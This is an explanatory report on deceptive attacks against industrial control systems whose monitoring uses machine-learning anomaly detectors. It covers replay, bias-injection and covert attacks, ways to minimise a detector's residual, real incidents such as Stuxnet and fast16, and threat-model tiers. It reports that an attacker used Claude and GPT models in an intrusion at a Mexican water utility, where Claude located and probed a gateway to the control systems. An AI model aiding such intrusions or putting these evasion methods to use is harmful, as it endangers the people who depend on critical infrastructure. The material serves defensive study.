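# Deceptive attacks on industrial control systems that use machine learning: threat models and the difficulty of detection

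## What is a deceptive attack on an industrial control system?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as water treatment, power generation or chemical production. In a deceptive attack, an attacker feeds the system false or misleading signals so that the people and software monitoring the process mistake an abnormal state for a normal one. Some plants now use machine learning for part of this monitoring, often in a detector, which is software that scores how far live data depart from normal operation and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. To do damage unnoticed at such a plant, an attacker has to deceive the detector as well as the staff.

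### From the sensor to the detector

A water tank is enough to show the parts. Suppose its floor measures 2 square metres, so that every 20 litres raise the level by 1 centimetre, and that it overflows at 100 centimetres. A pump draws off 20 litres a minute all the time. An inlet valve, when open, lets in 40. The level should stay between 40 and 80 centimetres. (All figures for this tank are illustrative.)

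A sensor measures the liquid level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and sets valves, pumps and other actuators. Here, the program opens the valve when the level falls to 40 centimetres and closes it when the level reaches 80. The level rises by 1 centimetre a minute for forty minutes, then falls at the same rate. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a reference work on such systems from the US standards institute NIST, calls this circuit of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop, and the target value that a controller works towards a set point.

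The PLC sends the reading to a supervisory computer, which is part of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system and may gather data from many PLCs. The supervisory computer shows the reading on the operator display, where staff monitor and control the process, and stores it in the historian, a database of past readings and commands. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies a layout in which the SCADA system also sends data to the detector. Commands travel the other way, from staff to the PLC and from the PLC to the valve, and an attacker can falsify those too.

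Who ends up with the false reading depends on where the attacker alters it:

| Where the attacker alters the reading | PLC acts on | Staff see | Detector scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between sensor and PLC | false value | false value | false value |
| Between PLC and supervisory computer | true value | false value | false value |
| Between supervisory computer and operator display | true value | false value | true value |
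| Just before the detector | true value | true value | false value |

In the top row, the PLC itself does the damage because it acts on false readings. If it receives a steady 60 centimetres while the valve is open, it doesn't close the valve when the water passes 80. If the readings are changed further along the path, the PLC still receives the true ones, and the attacker needs another way to disrupt the process, such as a false command to the valve. Erba and colleagues assume an attacker on the link between the PLCs and the supervisory computer, and note that access to the machine running the historian or the detector would also work.

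### Disturbing the process and hiding the disturbance

An attacker who holds the valve open past 80 centimetres disturbs the process, and the tank overflows twenty minutes later. The attacker can hide this by reporting a level that falls gently from 80, as if the valve had closed on time. Disturbing the process and hiding the disturbance may require separate access. If the attacker only disturbs the process, the evidence remains on the operator display. False reports alone do no direct harm, but they may lead staff to cause it. NIST lists inaccurate information sent to operators as a possible incident because it can disguise unauthorised changes and can prompt operators to take the wrong action. Stuxnet, the malware that altered the speed of nuclear centrifuges while reporting false sensor readings, both disturbed the process and hid the disturbance.

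Deception here means either hiding a disturbance or shaping it to look normal, so that it needs no hiding. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) describes a "low and slow" attack of the second kind, which aims to wear out actuators and degrade the product through small disturbances. In the paper's notation, the attack stays unnoticed if d(s, ŝ) < τ, where s is the state that the process reaches, ŝ is the state that the detector expects, d is a measure of the distance between them and τ is the alarm threshold. In the tank, an attacker might make the valve open and close somewhat more often than necessary. The valve would wear out early, even though every reading would be true and stay between 40 and 80 centimetres.

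### What machine learning does in plants

Besides detecting anomalies, a model attached to the tank might use sensor readings to estimate something that no sensor measures, such as the chlorine concentration at the outlet. It might identify the faulty component when the level is abnormal, forecast when the pump will need servicing, or set the valve itself. An operator might also ask a language model about last night's alarm. A false level reading can corrupt the input for any of these tasks.

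*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025), groups uses of machine learning by their place in the plant. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection. At the supervisory level, models monitor equipment for early signs of trouble. Models working on historian data predict maintenance needs, and others make recommendations to operators. Language models typically run in the business network on exported data. The agencies advise that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The list includes both established and potential uses and gives no counts.

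Counts of manufacturers that use AI come from business surveys, which disagree widely. According to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, 10.6% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used any AI in 2024, and only 2.8% used it to optimise production, a category that combines predictive maintenance, quality control and robots. Petroleum firms lead at 10.7%. The OECD considers predictive maintenance and quality control mature applications. It reports that models that tune a process as it runs face obstacles such as the high cost of failed experiments and resistance from operators.

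In a software vendor's survey from January 2026, 48% of 520 respondents had adopted predictive AI, far more than the EU figure (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). But the respondents were digital transformation leaders at mid-sized and large manufacturers on three continents, whereas the EU figure includes firms with a dozen staff. The EU figure is also becoming outdated, as the share of EU enterprises using AI across all sectors rose from 13.5% in 2024 to about 20% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

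*2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* (2024), from the security training body SANS, found that AI in control systems was "largely experimental". Few organisations applied it because of safety and reliability concerns and a lack of use cases. None of these figures separates out learned anomaly detectors, fault diagnosis or the estimation of unmeasured quantities, and the manufacturing surveys leave out water works and power plants. Learned monitoring is probably still a minority practice, more common in large process plants than elsewhere.

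### How a detector learns from normal data alone

Examples of attacks are scarce, and a plant can hardly produce them without damaging itself, so engineers train most of the detectors discussed here only on records of normal operation. They have to trust those records; corrupting them is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning. A model that has learned to predict normal behaviour should predict badly once the process does something else. The detector raises an alarm when the residual, the difference between the model's prediction and the sensor readings, grows too large.

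An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce a set of input readings as its output. The network usually narrows in the middle, so it cannot just copy the readings and has to rely on regularities, such as the fact that water flows in when the valve is open. If three readings from the tank, scaled from 0 to 1, are level 0.50, inflow 1.00 and valve 1.00 (open), a trained autoencoder might return 0.52, 0.97 and 0.99. The average squared difference is about 0.0005. If the valve reading changes to 0.00 (closed) while the inflow stays at 1.00, the autoencoder might return 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, because that pair never appeared in the training data. The average squared difference rises to about 0.11, which would trigger an alarm if the threshold were 0.05.

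A single odd reading may be noise, so many detectors average the error over a window of recent readings. With a window of three, one error of 0.11 among normal ones gives an average of about 0.04, which doesn't trigger the alarm, but two in a row give an average of about 0.07, which does. The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked, which other researchers had designed earlier, averages errors this way. Its threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data, so about one normal training reading in 200 exceeds it before averaging.

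The detector was tested on two water distribution systems. One was a simulation with 43 variables reported every 15 minutes, where the window covered 45 minutes. The other was WADI, a physical testbed in Singapore with 82 sensor signals reported every second, where the window covered 60 seconds. Before anyone tried to hide the attacks, the detector flagged 60% of attacked samples in the simulation and 68% on WADI (recall of 0.60 and 0.68), with false alarms on about 1% of normal samples. A shorter window or a lower threshold would catch more attacked samples but also raise more false alarms.

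A forecasting network looks ahead instead of copying. Given levels of 58, 59 and 60 centimetres at one-minute intervals with the valve open, it predicts 61. If the sensor reports 60.9, the residual is 0.1 and nobody need care. Suppose a leak halves the rate of rise. The sensor reports 60.5, the residual is 0.5, and because the network forecasts afresh from each new report, the residual stays near 0.5 minute after minute. No single value looks alarming, which is why such detectors often add residuals up:

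C(t) = C(t−1) + max(0, r(t) − μ − σ)

Here r(t) is the current residual, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals on the training data. With μ at 0 and σ at 0.2, each minute of the leak adds 0.3 to the sum, so a threshold of 1.5 produces an alarm on the fifth minute. The detector would miss a deviation of 0.15 centimetres a minute, which never adds to the sum but puts the tank's level off by 9 centimetres after an hour.

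In *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) built a detector of this type on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working water plant in Singapore whose recorded attacks are the field's most used benchmark. They used only the plant's first stage, which is nearly the same as the tank above. It has one tank, an inlet valve, two pumps, a flow sensor and a level sensor. The network had three layers of 100 units, and the detector kept two running sums over the last 100 values, one for high residuals and one for low ones. For the flow sensor, they set the thresholds at 1.5 and −3.78, which would have given two false alarms on the training data. The detector caught all three attacks in the recording: attempts to overflow the tank, burst a pipe and run the tank too low.

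They then hid the attack by falsifying the valve and pump states sent to the detector, choosing values that made the rising water look expected. They left the sensor readings unchanged. The sums for both sensors fell below the alarm thresholds. The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and the process, and worked on recorded data with no operator watching. The result therefore shows that such an attack is possible, but it is little evidence of how often one would succeed.

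More recent detectors follow the same procedure with different models. *PhaseNet++* (2026) trains its detector on seven days of normal operation, using 51 channels of SWaT data, and tests it on 36 attacks recorded over four further days. It sets the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data, without using the attack labels.

### Principal components and hand-written rules

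A detector can use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of a neural network. PCA finds the few directions along which normal data vary most and treats whatever lies off those directions as residual. In a second tank, for example, the pump runs at varying speed, and the outflow rises and falls with it. If pump speed and outflow are each measured in standard deviations from their own average, the normal points lie along a diagonal line. A reading of (1, 1) is on the line and has a residual of zero. A reading of (1, −1) means the pump is fast but little water is coming out. Both values are normal individually, but the nearest point on the line is (0, 0), which leaves a squared residual of 2. A reading of (3, 3) is on the line but far from the average, and PCA monitors usually keep a second score for that case. PCA takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but a straight line or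 flat plane describes a process poorly if its variables depend on one another in curved or switching ways.

Engineers can also write the rules themselves. The simplest rule is a permitted range. NIST describes supervisory software that stores the acceptable limits for each variable and the response to start when a value goes outside them. A range check on the tank would accept any level from 40 to 80 centimetres, even a false one. A rule based on physics is harder for a false reading to satisfy. Because water is conserved, the rate at which the level changes must equal inflow minus outflow, divided by the tank's floor area. If the flow meter shows 40 litres a minute coming in and the pump takes out 20, the level has to rise by 1 centimetre a minute. If the falsified level falls by 1 centimetre a minute instead, the residual is 2 centimetres a minute, and engineers can detect the falsification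 without any training data. However, they have to know the plant well enough to write such rules, and revise them when the plant changes.

### How this differs from fooling an image classifier

Most research on deceiving neural networks concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category. The attacker changes the pixels until the network picks the wrong category, but keeps the change small enough that a person still sees the original object. Zizzo and colleagues point out that the usual measures of a change's size, such as the largest change to any one pixel, mean much less in a control system. A false level reading can be off by 20 centimetres and still deceive everyone in the control room, because nobody there sees the true level, but it has to look plausible next to the other readings.

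The target differs as well. A detector of the autoencoder type has no categories whose probabilities an attacker could shift, only a residual to push down. Erba and colleagues state the attacker's task as follows: given true readings x that would raise an alarm, find changes δ that minimise

(1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))²

until the detector reports "safe". Here n is the number of readings and x̂ᵢ is the detector's reconstruction of the i-th altered reading.

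Unlike an attack on a still image, an attack on a control system is constrained by time. The attacker must supply each false value before the next reading is due, sometimes within milliseconds, and cannot change the values already sent. Zizzo and colleagues note that an attacker who cannot foresee how the process will respond can only choose the best value for the next step, and may reach a point from which no plausible continuation exists. When the attack starts also matters, because a system is easier to deceive at some points in its cycle than at others.

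The readings must be physically consistent with one another. For example, a pump that is off must show a speed of zero. But an attacker seldom controls all the readings. In a water network, the pumping stations may be kilometres from the reservoir and under separate PLCs, so a single break-in gives the attacker only some of the signals. Erba and colleagues tested how this limit affects replay, in which the attacker shows old, genuine readings in place of live ones. When the attacker could replace fewer than 95% of the readings, replay increased the number of alarms, because the old values no longer agreed with the live ones. In the tank example, if the attacker controls only the level reading and the flow meter and pump readings remain accurate, the only level that agrees with them is one that rises by 1 centimetre a minute.

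## Has deception of this kind been used in real attacks?

Attackers have shown plant staff false readings in several documented cases, and in at least one they fed the same readings to conventional software. Conventional software here means PLC programs, fixed alarm limits and simulation packages, whose rules are written by people rather than learned from data. Investigators have not described any of the incidents below as an attack on a plant's machine learning, but this is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

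### Stuxnet

The best-known case is Stuxnet, which targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) distinguishes two attacks, one that raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and one that changed the speed of their rotors. The rotor attack received most of the public attention, but the pressure attack came years earlier and was roughly ten times as complex, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013).

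The pressure attack used replay. According to the description reproduced in Quotables (2018), the malicious code sat inside the PLC, between the electrical inputs and outputs and the plant's own control program. Most of the time it passed the signals through. When a very specific combination of process conditions occurred, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them back in a loop for as long as the sabotage lasted. The control program kept running on these false readings, which also appeared on staff screens and went to any alarm software.

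In the water tank, this would mean altering the level reading before it reaches the PLC's program. Code inside the PLC can also give the attacker the near-complete control of readings that a replay attack requires, at least for the signals that pass through that PLC.

The damage Stuxnet did is harder to establish than its method. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* found that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010. But centrifuges of this type break often anyway, at rates of up to ten percent a year, so staff could attribute the broken machines to ordinary failure, and outside analysts have to distinguish sabotage from wear.

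### fast16 and the falsified simulations

In 2026 SentinelLabs, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, described fast16, sabotage software whose core components date from 2005 (Help Net Security, *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, 2026). It spread through Windows networks and altered the results of engineering simulations without any visible sign of a fault, but did not act on a plant directly. SentinelLabs, quoted by SecurityWeek, wrote that small, systematic errors of this kind could slow a research programme, wear out engineered systems over time or contribute to catastrophic damage.

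An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer and compare the results. The difference between them works like a residual, and fast16 was built to keep it small. It could infect other computers on the same network and make the second calculation wrong in the same way as the first.

Researchers differ on how narrow the target was. SentinelLabs identified three simulation packages that fast16 may have targeted, which engineers used for crash testing, structural analysis and environmental modelling, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*. Symantec, another security company, examined the code that corrupts the calculations and interpreted the target more narrowly, according to Help Net Security. One mechanism acted only in simulations of explosion or compression in which a material reached the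 density of uranium or plutonium compressed for a nuclear implosion. Another affected a calculation used only for high explosives. If Symantec is right, an engineer who tested the software on an everyday problem would probably have got a correct answer.

Iran is the suspected target because Iranian scientists had publicly acknowledged using one of the three packages. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), a separate analysis of the code, treats this link as only plausible. Botcrawl's *Fast16 Malware Targeted Microsoft Windows Engineering Software Before Stuxnet* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a victim. The 2005 date rests on timestamps in the files, which a programmer can alter. The code shows what fast16 could do, but it is not known whether it ever misled an engineer.

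### False displays in 2026

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies, reports that a group the agencies link to Iran has been disrupting PLCs at government sites, water systems and energy organisations since at least March 2026. The attackers altered PLC programs and falsified the data on operator displays. They also disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to staff. At one victim, they left the program's ordinary functions in place but added instructions that overrode the part that kept the process within safe limits.

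The attackers aimed the false displays at people. They did not have to deceive the alarms, because they had switched them off. A detector that received true sensor readings by another route might have flagged the change, but the advisory does not say whether any victim had one. It reports disruption and financial loss in a few cases, names no victims, and does not say how long staff believed the displays. The agencies wrote it to get owners to disconnect exposed PLCs from the internet, and it covers remedies in much more detail than effects.

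Attackers also changed the fuel levels shown to operators of storage tanks at US petrol stations, according to a CNN report summarised in Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026). The tank gauges were connected to the internet without a password. US officials said the false levels caused no physical damage. They suspected Iran but had too little forensic evidence to be sure.

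Attackers can also fake a danger instead of hiding one. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that in April 2026 a student in Taiwan imitated a legitimate radio on the high-speed railway and sent a general alarm. The alarm triggered emergency braking procedures and held up four trains for 48 minutes.

### Damage without false readings

Some of the most destructive recent attacks needed no false readings. In May 2026 an attacker took over the refrigeration controllers of an Israeli food producer. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports the account of Profero, the security firm that handled the response. The attacker changed set points and safety limits, switched the motorised valves to manual and fixed them open. The attack destroyed three compressors. Staff could see the temperature rising in the cold rooms and called in refrigeration engineers, who expected a mechanical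 fault but found that the attacker had locked them out of the central controller.

The attacker used some concealment, altering alarm limits on the older of the plant's two systems and entering the company's network with remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update. But nothing in Profero's account suggests that the temperature readings were false. Profero, which sells incident response, blames an Iranian state-directed group. No other investigator has published an account of what happened at the plant.

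An attack on a Polish heat and power plant on 29 December 2025 was just as open. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska, the national response team, reports in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* that the attacker stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down, though customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Nobody had falsified a reading, but the plant's managers first assumed that one of the contractors working there that day had caused the shutdown by mistake.

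The Hacker News reported that in October 2026 attackers remotely warmed fridges and freezers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to throw food away. Speed may have mattered more than concealment, since food spoils within hours.

Other attempts fail because of the attacker's own mistakes. ZionSiphon is malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, with functions meant to raise chlorine and pressure. The first known sample dates from 29 June 2025, days after a war between Iran and Israel, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026). Darktrace, a security company that analysed the code, found that an error in the malware's check for whether it has reached a target makes it delete itself. Help Net Security adds that the sabotage function only appends text to a configuration file, and that the code for communicating with industrial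 equipment is unfinished. Darktrace says a working version could have done real damage.

The cases differ in who or what received false information:

| Case | People | Conventional software | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, pressure attack | Old readings in a loop | The same loop, sent to the control program and alarms | Damage from this attack alone unknown |
| fast16 | False simulation results | None fed in; the malware altered the calculation itself | No confirmed victim |
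| US PLC campaign, 2026 | False operator displays | None reported; attackers disabled alarms | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases |
| US fuel gauges | False fuel levels | None reported | No physical damage |
| Israeli food producer | None reported | None reported | Three compressors destroyed |
| Polish heat and power plant | None reported | None reported | Short shutdown, supply maintained |

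### Has anyone attacked a plant's machine learning?

The table has no column for machine learning because none of its entries involve it. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes five attacks on control systems in detail for the second quarter of 2026, and none of those involve machine learning either. This is only weak evidence about whether such an attack has ever taken place.

There are few targets to begin with. An attacker who breaks into a plant at random will probably find no learned detector to deceive.

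Victims also disclose little. Kaspersky ICS CERT counted 163 incidents in that quarter, including only those that victims had publicly confirmed. The Polish plant reported its shutdown for information only, and CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of similar events on the same day. The investigation took more than three months. By then the plant had erased its PLCs' logs by resetting them to get them running again, and the attacker had wrecked the device used to enter the network. If the attacker had also altered a detector's inputs, the evidence of that could easily have been lost too.

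A successful deception would leave no alarm to investigate. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) argues that nobody would ever have discovered the pressure attack without the later, less sophisticated variant. fast16 became public about 21 years after the date in its files.

A missed attack does not prove that someone deceived the detector, because detectors also miss attacks that nobody tried to hide. To prove deception, an investigator would need a trustworthy copy of the true readings to compare with what the detector received.

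Because of these obstacles, several attacks could have happened without any becoming public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers had deceived learned detectors at five plants and that each case had a one in ten chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The lack of reported cases is some evidence against a long series of destructive attacks. A burst pipe or a ruined compressor is visible whatever the detector shows, so such a series would probably have become known, even if investigators misunderstood the cause. Small disturbances that wear out equipment, like those that Pasikhani and colleagues describe, could be mistaken for ordinary ageing. Attackers have also had little need to deceive detectors, because they can stop a turbine without doing so when a PLC is open to the internet or still has its default password.

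### What attackers know about the process

Reaching an industrial controller takes less skill than knowing what to do with it. According to Help Net Security, the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial controllers between September and November 2025. All the attempts to write data came from a single machine. Kaspersky's researchers, quoted in the same article, call many modern attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

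Help Net Security takes the food plant and ZionSiphon as proof that process knowledge determines whether an attack causes damage or fails. The food plant supports this well, because the attacker knew which valves would ruin a compressor. ZionSiphon is weaker evidence because a programming error made it delete itself, and knowledge of water treatment would not have prevented that error.

AI models might supply some of the missing knowledge. The most detailed evidence comes from an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker had shown no earlier interest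 in industrial systems and had asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that linked this network to the industrial systems, identified it without any industrial context in its instructions, and rated it a valuable target. It then tried lists of passwords, which failed. Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker entered the control system.

Help Net Security concludes that a model able to do this supplies "exactly the ingredient" that has kept such attacks rare. Dragos, more cautiously, assesses that current models give attackers no new industrial capability but make industrial systems easier to notice for someone already in the office network. The files support the cautious reading. Claude identified a gateway, which falls far short of working out which valve to open or which false reading would look plausible. Dragos also has a commercial interest, since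 it sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends more monitoring in its article. This was only one intrusion, and it ended before the attacker could show any knowledge of pumps or chlorine.

In August 2026, five US agencies warned in a joint advisory, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), that attackers are using AI-written scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools against Siemens PLCs in the United States. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools, but they give no measurement of the reduction. Their evidence is of reconnaissance and tool testing, which they interpret as preparation for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise notes that the activity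 has mostly stopped short of confirmed destructive attacks. The disguise is meant to fool security staff watching the network, and would not make a false level reading agree with the flow meter.

Attackers can also learn about a process from the plant itself. In the campaign linked to Iran, they copied the program files from PLCs before changing them. Such files can show which sensor controls which valve and the limits at which the equipment shuts down. The FBI found an altered program at one victim that kept its normal functions but overrode its safe limits, which suggests that somebody had studied the original. The FBI does not mention AI in connection with that change.

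## What must the attacker know and control?

From the program files copied from US PLCs, the attackers could learn about the process but not about a detector running on another computer, and knowing the program did not by itself let them falsify a reading. Researchers who test deceptive attacks have to decide how much of each ability to grant the attacker, and their results depend heavily on that decision. A threat model states the assumptions. For a plant with a learned detector, it has to answer five questions:

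1. What does the attacker want to achieve?
2. What does the attacker know about the process?
3. What does the attacker know about the detector?
4. Which signals can the attacker read?
5. Which signals can the attacker change, and when?

An attacker may want to damage equipment, wear it out, spoil the product, blind the detector or set off false alarms. The goal determines how long the deception has to last. An attacker who wants to overflow the water tank has to hide the open valve for about twenty minutes, but one who wants to wear the valve out may have to go unnoticed for months. Pasikhani and colleagues train an attack program to cause wear, worsen the product and evade detection at the same time. Its reward at each step is αD + β(1 − C), where D measures the disturbance to the process, C measures how easy the action is to detect, and α and β weight the two terms.

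An attacker who wants false alarms has the opposite task of making a safe plant look dangerous. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier experiment on power-grid control software in which an attacker with only limited knowledge of the grid used false data to do this.

### Placing attacks by knowledge and access

Teixeira and colleagues compress the last four questions into three axes. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows in advance about the process, the controller and the detector. Disclosure resources are the signals that the attacker can read during the attack. Disruption resources are the means of changing something, whether a reading, a command or the process itself. At time step k the attack is

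aₖ = g(K, Iₖ)

where K is the advance knowledge, Iₖ is everything the attacker has intercepted so far, aₖ is the set of changes made and g is the attacker's strategy. The attack succeeds if it drives the process out of its safe region while the residual stays below the alarm threshold.

An eavesdropper has only disclosure resources and cannot disturb the system. An attacker who only blocks messages has disruption resources but no disclosure resources. The researchers blocked sensor messages with a probability of 90% on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks controlled over a wireless network, and the water levels hardly changed.

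Replay requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker must be able to read every signal that the attack will falsify. Doing the damage can require more knowledge than hiding it. On the rig, the researchers stole water from an upper tank while replaying old readings from one sensor, and the detector raised no alarm. They had to know how the tanks were connected to ensure that the theft would affect only that sensor. They started the replay about ten seconds before opening the tap and continued it for about 100 seconds after closing it, until the levels had recovered.

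False data injection, the replacement of true readings or commands with chosen false ones, varies widely in what the attacker must know and control. Bias injection, which adds an offset that grows slowly to a fixed value, requires relatively little. The attacker needs no live readings and only has to know how a constant offset eventually shifts the process and the residual. An offset on one pump command and one sensor reading made a tank on the rig overflow after about 155 seconds, again without an alarm. At the other extreme, some studies of power grids assumed an attacker with a perfect model of the grid.

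A zero-dynamics attack requires exact knowledge of the process and control of all actuator commands, but no access to sensor readings. The attacker calculates commands that push the process away from its normal state while the sensor readings stay the same. One such attack emptied a tank in about 25 seconds. A pump then reached its limit, the attacker's model stopped being accurate, and the alarm went off too late to help.

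The covert attack requires the most knowledge and control. The attacker fully knows the process, the controller and the detector, and can read and change every sensor and actuator signal. The attacker can therefore calculate how the disturbance changes each sensor reading and subtract that change.

Knowledge and access can therefore partly replace each other. An attacker who can record and replace every reading doesn't need a model, while having an exact model removes the need for readings. The rig is weak evidence about real plants, however, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold for illustration and had their own model of the tanks when they played the attacker.

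### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Machine learning researchers use a simpler scale, in which the attacker knows the detector fully (white-box), partly (grey-box) or not at all (black-box). These labels cover only the third of the five questions. Erba and colleagues therefore specify the attacker's access separately. Their attacker may read and change every signal, read every signal but change only some, or read and change only the signals of one captured substation. In another variant, the attacker has only a little recorded normal data to learn from. So a white-box attacker in their study may control all 82 signals of the WADI testbed or only a handful.

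Researchers also disagree on what "black-box" means. Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker doesn't know the detector's design or threshold and never queries it, because an abnormal-looking query could raise the alarm. But the attacker knows that the detector works by reconstructing its input, and trains a separate network on the plant's normal data to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones.

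Pasikhani and colleagues' black-box attacker doesn't know the detector's architecture, parameters or features. However, the researchers first train the attack program against detectors that were themselves trained on data from the researchers' own testbed. They then test it against new detectors, trained on different features, in a plant that behaves differently. A real attacker could train a program this way only after building a reasonably accurate imitation of the plant.

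In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026), the attacker cannot query the detector and has no substitute detector or recording of normal traffic to practice with. The attacker can only choose when to send the attack's own messages, and must guess the length of the time windows into which the detector groups messages. The target is also different, since these detectors classify network traffic and do not check whether a tank level is plausible.

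The label "grey-box" can hide even more assumptions about the attacker. In an appendix, Pasikhani and colleagues specify that their grey-box attacker knows which families of detector are in use and how those detectors typically prepare data, and has data from the normal operation of a similar plant. Where the set-up allows it, the attacker also receives a noisy signal, at most once a second, showing whether the detector has raised an alarm. That signal could be more useful than knowing the detector's architecture, because it shows the attacker which actions to avoid.

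The paper is also inconsistent about what its attacker can change. In the main text, the attacker can interfere with set points and level readings, but in the appendix it can only delay a few signals briefly and cannot change their values. One of the appendix tables still contains citation markers of the kind a chatbot leaves behind, so its details need checking before anyone relies on them. Still, the direction of the result is plausible. For the paper's slow attack, recall was about 0.7 against the black-box attacker, about 0.3 against the grey-box one and at most 0.001 against the white-box one.

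### Constraints that come from the plant

False readings have to fit the true ones around them. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of fit. Spatial consistency means readings taken at the same moment agree with one another. Temporal consistency means each reading follows plausibly from the last, including at the points where false data begin and end. If the attacker starts a replay at 45 centimetres when the true level is 75, the jump reveals the attack even though every replayed value is genuine.

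Sensors that the attacker doesn't control can expose a mismatch with the falsified readings. Erba and Tippenhauer compare this to replaying old security camera footage of a public place, where anyone with another view can tell from the weather or daylight that the footage is old.

These constraints limit the attacker only if a person or a system checks them. One of the published detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer examined analyses each sensor separately, so it cannot detect contradictions between sensors. Erba and Tippenhauer falsified readings without any model of the physics, and three of the four detectors they tested were vulnerable. A person could have recognised the false signals, so an attacker who must also deceive control room operators may need to know more about the process than these experiments suggest.

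The attacker also has to compute each set of false values before the next report is due. Erba and colleagues' white-box attack searches for suitable values by trial and error, and took an average of 0.60 seconds per step for WADI, which reports every second. The standard deviation was 0.41 seconds, so some values would probably have arrived late. Their black-box attack took about 5 milliseconds because the network is trained in advance. Both attacks were fast enough for the simulated water system, which reports every 15 minutes.

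The attacker's deadline depends on where they intercept the readings. Someone who falsifies readings on their way to the detector has until the next report. An attacker between the sensor and the PLC has to keep up with the controller, which typically updates every 1 to 50 milliseconds, according to Pasikhani and colleagues.

The attacker's position also determines whether the detector and the controller receive the same data. In the set-up of Teixeira and colleagues, both receive the same data because the detector runs alongside the controller. A false reading therefore changes what the controller does, which changes the process and all later readings. The attacker has to allow for this reaction. In the set-up of Erba and colleagues, the attacker falsifies only the data sent on from the PLC, and so can adjust them without causing such a reaction.

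### Blakely's four tiers

Researchers can turn assumptions about knowledge into test data by limiting how far an attacker moves each signal. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, does this for a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test facility. He adds artificial disturbances to records of normal operation, at four levels of severity:

- **T1:** The attacker knows the range in which each signal normally moves, and keeps to its usual values.
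- **T2:** The attacker knows the physics and how signals depend on one another, and moves them well away from their usual values but within their limits.
- **T3:** The attacker knows the physics and is willing to push signals to their limits.
- **T4:** The attacker knows nothing and ignores the limits. This tier serves as a control.

For most disturbances, the size comes from a random draw:

x = ℓ + S·b

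Here ℓ is the signal's lower limit, S is the width of its permitted range and b is a random number between 0 and 1. We draw b from a beta distribution, whose two parameters determine where the draws cluster. At T1 the draws vary as much as the signal does in normal operation. At T2 their standard deviation is normally one sixth of the permitted range. At T3 they cluster at the two ends of the range.

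Suppose a controller holds the level in another tank near 55 centimetres, and the permitted range is 0 to 100. Using Blakely's parameters for one simulator signal of this shape, the standard deviation is about 5 centimetres for T1, 17 for T2 and 37 for T3. T4 widens the range at each end by ten times the signal's normal standard deviation, so draws can range from −50 to 150 centimetres, including physically impossible levels. In the detector tests, Blakely cut such values back to the permitted range. The limits have to be set separately for each signal. On the simulator, the fastest permitted rates of change differ by a factor of about 5,200, partly because the signals have different units.

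T2 is the most useful tier for judging a detector because its disturbances do not trigger simple limit alarms but are often far from normal operation. T1 disturbances are designed to resemble ordinary variation, and limit alarms can catch some disturbances at T3 and T4.

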